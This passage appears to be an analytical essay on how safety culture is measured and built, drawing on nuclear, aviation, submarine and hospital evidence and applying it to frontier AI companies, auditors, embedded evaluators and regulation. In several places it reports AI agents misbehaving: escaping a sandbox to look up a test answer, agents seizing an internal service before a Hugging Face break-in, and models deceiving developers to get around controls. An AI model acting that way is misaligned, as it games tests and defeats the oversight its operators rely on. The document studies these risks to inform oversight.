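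Measuring performance a year after the survey makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a badly run plant usually stays badly run for more than a year. Morrow and colleagues also describe a five-year study by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin in which a group's climate predicted how motivated its members were to work safely. Safe behaviour predicted fewer accidents the following year, but climate did not. This fits the idea that climate affects accidents through people's behaviour, but it also suggests that a climate survey is a rather indirect warning of accidents. Deliberately changing the climate in a trial would give stronger evidence than these correlations.

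### From small injuries to catastrophes

None of the 63 sites had a meltdown during the study, and meltdowns are too rare for anyone to run the same test on them. Suppose that a weak safety culture doubles the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that 30 of a country's 60 reactors have a weak culture. The country could expect about one such accident every 110 years, so researchers would need many centuries of data to confirm that culture had doubled the risk.

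Because disasters are rare, researchers study frequent, minor harm and hope that it has the same causes as disasters, which it often doesn't. In April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the *Deepwater Horizon*, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work. That evening the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers. Wearing harnesses and holding handrails prevents common injuries, but it doesn't stop a crew from misreading the pressure in a well, as this one did.

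It is unclear from the injury statistics whether safety climate matters less for serious harm. Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 between climate and all later injuries, but only −0.08 when they limited the analysis to studies that counted the more serious injuries. The second figure came from two samples with 50 groups in total, far too few to distinguish it from the first.

Most of the evidence linking safety culture to catastrophes comes from inquiries held afterwards. For example, the National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concluded that the lack of a strong nuclear safety culture was an important contributing factor in the 2011 disaster. In such inquiries, investigators can trace how a particular attitude led to a particular decision, which a correlation cannot show. The weakness of this method is that investigators start from the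 plant that failed and rarely search as hard for the same attitudes at plants that had no accident.

Minor incidents may be a better guide to serious ones at AI companies than on oil rigs. An agent that escapes a sandbox to look up a test answer gets past some of the same barriers as one that escapes to do serious damage, whereas a twisted ankle has little in common with a blowout. If so, how staff respond to small escapes should give some indication of how they would respond to a large one. This measure would still miss dangers that no small incident has yet revealed.

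### Scores for published promises

Outsiders usually can't survey an AI company's staff, so they have mostly rated what the companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

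Stelling and colleagues set an aspirational standard and expected a young industry to score low. The low scores are less telling than the 54% a company would get by copying the best existing answer to every criterion. The gap between the median score and the combined best answers was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20% and the best answers added up to 75%, so most companies could have tripled their scores by making commitments their rivals had already made.

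Culture is one of six parts of the governance score. Three criteria cover it: whether leaders set the right tone, whether the company works to build a risk culture, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on this part. Culture has little effect on the total score, because governance makes up only a quarter of it.

Each criterion has a scale from 0%, for a subject the framework never mentions, to 100%. A bare mention gets 10%, limited information 25%, a structured approach with important gaps 50%, and substantial detail 75%. A framework whose only sentence on speaking up is "We encourage employees to raise concerns" would probably get 10%. If the company added an anonymous channel and a ban on retaliation, it might get 50%, and naming the person who investigates and the deadline for a reply could bring it to 75%. Wording such as "we will" scores higher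 than "we may". On a related criterion, having an executive in charge of risk, Anthropic got 75% for describing such a post in detail, three companies got 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a promise was present but could not tell whether it was any good or whether the company kept it. A company could therefore gain 65 points on speaking up just by rewriting its framework. Elon Musk's company xAI had promised in its framework to share test results, but it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. It still scored 16%, close to the median. Conversely, a careful company with a vague framework would get a low mark.

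Because a framework mostly records stated values, the scores are a fair measure of how much a company has publicly committed to, but a poor measure of the assumptions its engineers work by. They also go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the top-scoring policy, dated May 2025, after nine months. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

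### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, publishes a broader rating called the AI Safety Index. For the latest edition, released in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six categories. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the experts drew on public information and the companies' answers to a questionnaire.

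Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The category closest to safety culture is governance and accountability. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic led that category and four of the other five. No company got an A in any category.

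Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer the institute's questionnaire. Mistral, which came last, told reporters that the Index did not suit its way of developing models, which it lets users download and modify. The experts had less information about these companies, so a low grade may partly reflect the lack of a response. Not answering is also weak evidence about how a company treats outside scrutiny, though a small firm may not have had staff available to complete the questionnaire.

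The Index can capture some conduct that a single framework would not. The institute pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped promises to stop development at a certain level of risk. Comparing old and new versions of a promise shows what a company did when the promise became inconvenient, which is better evidence of its culture than the wording of either version. But an overall grade also reflects matters such as present harms from chatbots, so a C+ does not show whether an engineer at Anthropic can stop a launch.

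Different raters also rank the same companies differently. SaferAI's study put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained firmer commitments, and that other raters gave credit for published safety research and reports on individual models. Both rankings could be right about what they measured, but neither measured safety culture itself.

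### Inspectors and auditors

The nuclear industry uses several kinds of evidence to measure safety culture. Wasil and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign experts to a plant, where they watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions. The experts look at, for example, how managers allocate money for safety and whether staff understand the risks and how to report them. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* draws on six years of similar evidence from a workforce questionnaire, interviews with managers and group discussions with workers.

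Combining methods is useful because it exposes disagreements between sources. If an AI company's managers say that anyone can stop a test, but its engineers say they would ask permission first and its records contain no case of an engineer stopping one, the engineers' account is more believable. Relying only on a framework or a manager's interview would lead to the wrong conclusion.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff at AI companies and see confidential material such as governance records and the allocation of computing power. It argues that risk comes from the interaction of models, computing hardware and company governance, so an audit of one model can miss it. An auditor with the allocation records could have settled whether OpenAI's Superalignment team got its promised 20%, a dispute that outsiders had to follow through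 anonymous sources and resignations.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first is the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. The upper two are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. Until then, an audit of safety culture would be most reliable at companies that are already honest with the auditor.

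Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic, in-depth assessments of safety culture, which they say changes more slowly than software. This is reasonable for a nuclear plant whose staff stay for decades, but at a company that reorganises its safety teams twice in a month, an annual assessment may describe people who no longer work together. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. To address this, they suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a company it has audited.

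### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators get closer to daily work than a visiting auditor. Banks, meat plants and nuclear sites already have inspectors on the premises. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts to do this at AI companies. In March 2026, one person from METR spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The evaluators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

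Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements, Anthropic in October and OpenAI in November. The table compares their announcements with what Charnock and colleagues recommended in September.

| | Charnock and colleagues' recommendation | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Several organisations where one lacks the expertise | Six people from METR, and other evaluators on narrower terms | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
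| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Similar to an employee's, for METR | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Right to publish | Detailed reports at least every quarter, under the evaluator's editorial control | METR can publish, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish independently |
| Redaction | Narrow, and never just because a finding is unfavourable | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

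Anthropic's terms for METR look stronger on access, since an agreed scope can keep an evaluator away from the part of the company that has problems. OpenAI has more organisations examining it, and one may notice what another misses. OpenAI's right to redact could be harmless or serious, because a company can call almost anything confidential. As a safeguard, Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators say in each report whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Delays matter most when a launch is near, because a report published after the launch can't influence it.

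These evaluators will mainly study technical safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with agent monitoring, limits on what agents can do, and alignment. But they also want evaluators to check whether staff pass on and review alarms from monitors, which is a direct way to observe culture. An evaluator at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked the on-call staff that same week why they let the agents' test continue.

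Six people can't watch a company of more than 5,000, so METR will have to choose where to look. Staff are also likely to take more care over an alarm when an evaluator sits nearby, which is good for safety but may make their usual behavior harder to measure. Over time, evaluators who eat lunch with the staff every day could come to share their assumptions. Replacing some evaluators each year would help, but METR would lose people who had learned how the company works.

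### Asking the staff

None of this is an independent survey of a frontier developer's employees. A survey that outsiders ran and published would come closest to what Morrow and colleagues did for nuclear plants. Charnock and colleagues include questionnaires and interviews among the methods available to embedded evaluators, so the new arrangements could make such a survey possible.

A safety culture survey would not need to be large to describe a company as a whole. A random sample of 400 employees would give percentages accurate to within about five points, if everyone in it answered. It is harder to learn about the small groups whose decisions matter most. Suppose that 4,950 employees give their company 80 out of 100 for safety, and the 50 who run its release tests give it 30. The company's average would be 79.5, which would look excellent. Surveyors would need answers from nearly all of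 those 50, so those employees would have to trust them. To earn that trust, surveyors could keep the raw answers from the company and publish results only for groups of ten or more.

Employees also have reasons to rate their company's safety culture generously. Many own shares, and a bad result could lower the price. The incentive would be stronger if regulators relied on the results, as they might under the proposal by Wasil and colleagues. Managers would soon learn which questions mattered to regulators and tell their teams how to answer them.

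Answers about conduct are harder to coach than answers about attitudes, because outsiders can check what people did. If 90% of on-call staff say they would pause a test after a severe alarm, an embedded evaluator can look up what they did after the last 20 severe alarms.

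## Whether a safety culture can be built on purpose

Sociologists doubt that managers can fix a weak safety culture with training courses, posters and speeches about putting safety first, though managers often try. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Susan Silbey (2009) reviewed the literature promoting safety culture and found hardly any mention of power, inequality or conflicting interests. She argued that culture grows out of what people do at work every day, including their struggles over whose judgement counts, so nobody can design one and be confident of the result. Kroll and colleagues repeat her complaint that engineers treat culture "like an operating system to be installed".

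Silbey also thought that talk of culture tends to shift responsibility to the people with the least authority. In 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP named worker fatigue as a root cause. An independent panel attributed the fatigue to management, which relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. The panel also found that BP had so many safety initiatives that they overloaded managers and workers.

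James Reason, who listed just culture among the elements of safety culture, sided with the managers. In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), he wrote that a company can build a safety culture by making and assembling its parts. But like Silbey, he had little faith in slogans. He thought it was nearly impossible to change adults' shared values on purpose, but quite possible to change their shared practices, such as how they report mistakes. Andrew Hopkins, who studies industrial accidents, reached a similar conclusion. Understanding Society's *Safety culture or safety behavior?* (2018) describes his view that companies spend heavily on changing how workers think and feel about safety, often with disappointing results.

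If managers can install a safety culture, a good course should change attitudes and then behaviour, and a programme that works in one place should work in another. If Silbey is right, courses and posters will do little unless managers also change who can stop the work, and the same programme will produce different results in different places. James Reason would expect slogans to fail and new routines to succeed, as long as managers maintain the routines.

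James Reason pointed out that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between airlines, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributed most of the gap to safety culture, but airlines also differ in wealth, airports and regulators. Deliberate attempts to change an organisation are a better test.

### The submarine safety programme

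The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), delivered to Congress, gives the US Navy's best explanation, which is that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. *Thresher* had about 3,000 joints of this type. During its last shipyard visit, inspectors tested 145 of them, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard.

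Within two months the Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE. Its only purpose is to keep water out of a submarine and make sure it can return to the surface. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Workers must document and sign for each job that affects this purpose, and without that evidence the Navy won't certify the submarine, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". One office sets the technical standards and another manages cost and schedule, so a manager who is running late can't relax a standard to catch up. A third office audits everybody, including headquarters.

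The programme also includes training, in which staff listen every year to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. According to a presentation by Rear Admiral Duryea, everyone from new workers to three-star admirals must pass an exam.

SUBSAFE's record depends partly on how one counts USS *Scorpion*, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. Sullivan told Congress that *Scorpion* was not SUBSAFE-certified and that the evidence pointed to a cause the programme would not have prevented. The Navy can therefore say it has never lost a certified submarine. Kroll and colleagues count *Scorpion* as covered by the programme, and write that the Navy had cut safety-critical work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner.

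Both descriptions can be true, because the programme existed in 1968 but had not reached every vessel. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which runs it, dates its full implementation to that year. Nobody has established why *Scorpion* sank. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1999), leaking valves had limited the submarine to a depth of 300 feet, although the Navy said after the loss that it had been in excellent mechanical condition. An article from the Naval Submarine League cites a claim that the overhaul was the cheapest in the American submarine fleet's history.

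Medical researchers would probably count the loss in the safety programme's record. They usually compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if they never took it, because otherwise a drug that many people stop taking would look better than it is. A safety programme that the Navy can postpone for a vessel it needs urgently has a similar weakness.

SUBSAFE's record is impressive even with *Scorpion* included. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Three of those losses came after the Second World War, a rate of one every six years, which is the fairer comparison. At that rate, the Navy would have lost six or seven more submarines by the time Sullivan testified in 2003, but it lost only *Scorpion*. If losses occur at random, the chance of so few is about 1%. Better submarine designs may explain part of the improvement.

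The programme needed continual upkeep. In the mid-1980s, after about twenty years, reviewers found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff had begun to treat requirements as goals. By then, the Navy had already made the audit office independent. The loss of *Challenger* in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

The Navy clearly built SUBSAFE on purpose, which counts against the strongest version of Silbey's view. But much of what it built was a division of power, and it built this after a disaster that its staff still hear about every year. Many of the submarines' designers and senior managers also go to sea on the first trials, so they share the danger. An AI company could most easily copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope. It might choose one boundary, such as the one between its agents and the internet, and refuse to run a test until somebody had signed the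 evidence that the boundary would hold.

### Training crews to speak up

In December 1978 a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to change his plan. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines then developed crew resource management, training in which junior crew practise stating a concern plainly and captains practise asking whether anyone has one.

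Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Trainees generally liked it, and most studies that measured attitudes or behaviour found some improvement, but the effect on accidents was unclear. Robert Helmreich and colleagues had explained in 1999 that accident rates could not provide a test because crashes are too rare and airlines' courses differ too much. They also reported that some pilots rejected the training and that improvements in attitudes faded without refresher courses.

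Hospitals have more deaths to count, so they can test such training more easily. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared American veterans' hospitals whose surgical teams had taken a similar course with others still waiting for it. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% at the 34 untrained ones. The hospitals were not assigned to the training at random, so the trained ones may have been better prepared to improve.

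Kroll and colleagues accept that team training can substantially improve safety when it helps people overcome deference to rank. They add that a junior pilot's objection will prevail only if the airline has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. An airline that trains co-pilots to object and then penalises captains for late arrivals gives its crews contradictory lessons.

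### Copying a success in hospitals

The best-known attempt to change safety culture in medicine began in Michigan, where 103 intensive-care units tried to reduce infections from central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein. Staff followed five steps, including washing their hands and removing lines that a patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit joined a programme to improve its safety culture. Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported in 2006 that average infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of central-line use within 18 months.

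England copied the project and called it Matching Michigan. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 that more than 200 units had joined in stages, so that researchers could compare units before and after training. The infection rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to about 1.5, but it was already falling before the training and did not fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients picked up before reaching intensive care also declined. Bion and colleagues concluded that the programme had probably coincided with a general improvement in infection control across English hospitals.

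The English result casts some doubt on the Michigan result, because Michigan had no comparison group and may have benefited from a similar trend. A randomised trial by Jill Marsteller and colleagues (2012) in 45 American units suggests that the method can work. The infection rate fell from about 4.5 to 1.3 in units that started immediately, and from 2.7 to 2.2 in those that waited. The first group had more room to improve, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

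Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues, who observed English units during the programme, found that many staff saw it as another government order and thought they were already doing what it required. In Michigan, hospitals had volunteered for a project led by clinicians. Silbey's theory would predict this difference, since the same steps meant different things to people with different histories. But England's average infection rate was also half of Michigan's at the start, so any programme had less room to lower it.

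Surgical checklists produced a similar disagreement.

| | Eight cities (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in rich and poor countries | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

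Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals adopted a checklist, and neither had a control group. The Ontario changes were not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist may have saved some lives there, but it did not come close to halving deaths as in the first study.

Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in about 98% of operations. Those figures don't show whether surgeons stopped to discuss the patient or a nurse ticked the boxes alone. The hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part and introduced the checklist with help from the researchers. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced a checklist to surgical departments in random order and found that complications fell from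 19.9% to 11.5%.

Reason's view that new routines can change how people work fits these results best, with Silbey's qualification that they probably won't if staff see them as somebody else's paperwork. Two randomised trials found large improvements, which counts against the view that a safety culture can't be built on purpose. But Ontario adopted the routines without getting the benefit, so a company that copies a rival's safety framework shouldn't assume it will get the same results.

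### What an AI company could adopt

The simplest way to change who can stop the work is to appoint a senior risk officer who must approve a model before it is trained or released. Under the Anthropic framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, a Responsible Scaling Officer approved such decisions and made sure the policy had enough resources. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge them, and someone who does both ends up checking their own work. In OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group fills this role by making recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and a board committee can then reverse their decision. An officer's approval becomes a formality if the person who wants the launch also sets the officer's pay, or if the officer receives the papers only the evening before the decision.

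Internal auditors are employees who examine other people's work and report to the board. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, did not mention internal audit in their frameworks. Microsoft did best by placing its framework under its existing audit procedures. Anthropic committed to outside reviews roughly once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that staff had run every required test without checking whether the tests were any good. SUBSAFE's auditors avoid this problem by inspecting the submarine as well as the paperwork.

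Near-miss reporting lets people learn from accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach and survived, but United warned only its own pilots. The American aviation regulator then funded a national reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days normally escapes any penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident, or the pilot has another violation in the past five years. According to Reason, the system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in all of 1995.

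AI companies keep incident logs, and some exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A closer copy of the aviation system would accept confidential reports from engineers at any company and publish the lessons without names. It would need an operator that replies quickly and can't punish anyone. A target for the number of reports would spoil the system, because staff could meet it with trivial ones.

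British Airways learns from incidents that nobody reports by scanning flight recorders for unsafe events. If an event is serious, a union representative discusses it with the crew without telling management who they were. AI companies already record what their agents do, so they could adopt a similar system. When monitoring shows that somebody overrode an alarm, a trusted colleague could ask them why before a manager learns their name.

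Drills show whether people can do what the plan expects of them. NVIDIA promised "regular safety drills" in its framework and got the highest score for risk culture in the SaferAI study. Some software companies go further and deliberately break parts of their live systems to see whether staff can restore them, a practice called chaos engineering. A drill loses most of its value if staff know the date and script in advance, or if the company repeats one it passed last year.

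Hiring from aviation or nuclear power could bring in people who are surprised by things AI staff no longer notice. David Robinson's account suggests that OpenAI had few such people around its launches. Google engineers informally studied colleagues who had worked in safety-critical industries, and found that those industries shared an emphasis on rehearsing disasters and examining failures afterwards. As with official critics, though, a former reactor inspector hired just to give talks would only make the company look well scrutinised.

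The last measure is to agree in advance which findings will stop the work. Large internet companies do this with an error budget. A service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once it has used those minutes, engineers delay new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule this, but they have to justify it in a written review, which discourages casual overrides. Kroll and colleagues think it works because leaders have committed beforehand to valuing reliability over the next launch. The method allows some failure, so it would suit unanswered alarms better than escapes by dangerous agents, for which the budget should be close to zero.

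METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that 9 of 12 companies had set conditions for halting a release and 8 had set them for halting development. Many of these conditions leave room for discretion. For example, xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", so the decision would still have to be argued during an emergency. OpenAI's delay of Astra shows that a firmer rule can make a difference, but a company can also remove such a rule, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause.

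Of these six measures, agreeing on which findings are decisive and giving an independent officer the power to enforce them probably matter most, because the others mainly produce information that somebody must be willing to act on. No one has tested any of the six in a controlled trial at an AI company. A large developer could do so fairly cheaply by introducing a new drill or reporting system to its teams in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with their checklist.

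### Whether law can require a culture

The European Union has come closest to requiring a safety culture. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act, and includes a measure on promoting "a healthy risk culture". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), staff must be able to challenge decisions about risk and have channels for raising concerns, and risk managers need independence and incentives to estimate risk correctly. A neighbouring measure covers their resources. The Code also suggests evidence of success, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use.

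OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the relevant chapter. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. The measure's requirements are the right ones, but it is much easier for officials in Brussels to check whether a channel exists than whether anybody trusts it.

Incident reporting is easier to enforce because it concerns events. The rules differ mainly in their deadlines.

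| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as injuries from loss of control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly similar incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

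The EU also requires a root cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has to explain an incident's causes to an outsider may investigate more thoroughly, though it may also have its lawyers write the explanation.

Most of these duties begin only once something has gone badly wrong. The alarm at OpenAI in June 2026, when agents took control of an internal service, came before the break-in at Hugging Face, and no one had yet been hurt. California does require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was running a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way about whether it had to report the incident. For most near misses, regulators will still depend on what companies choose to tell them.

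SB 53 also makes a company's safety framework binding, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A bigger problem may be that companies can be fined for breaking promises they didn't have to make. A cautious lawyer would advise writing "we may" instead of "we will", which would make the framework less useful to the engineer who wants to quote it.

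The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also a set of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check. Several of the companies already have safety teams and could meet that commitment by renaming one. The auditors could add more if they can see how a company makes decisions and can publish unwelcome findings.

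Sceptics think rules like these produce only compliance, and Ontario's checklist figures are a good example. Voluntary codes can have the same result, so Kroll and colleagues think outside forces have to bind a company wherever safety conflicts with its interests.

The opposing view is that regulation made airlines and nuclear companies careful. The American aviation regulator gave up some of its power to punish in return for honest reports, and in the 1990s it required airlines to provide crew training. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up an institute that sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, then grades it. Chief executives hear each other's grades, and a poor one can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies accepted this partly because another accident at any plant could have closed them all, and partly because a government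 regulator was ready to act if the institute failed. Better equipment also made flying and nuclear power safer, so no one can say how much of the improvement came from regulation.

In these industries, people who understand the work visit regularly, and a bad result has consequences for the company. Ontario, by contrast, asked hospitals to report a percentage. AI law so far looks more like Ontario's approach, because it mostly requires companies to publish documents and report harm. A regulator that wanted to influence culture could require proof that a named person can stop a launch, send inspectors to review the last few times that person was overruled, and protect companies that report near misses early. It would need inspectors who understand frontier models, and most people with that knowledge already work for the companies they would inspect.
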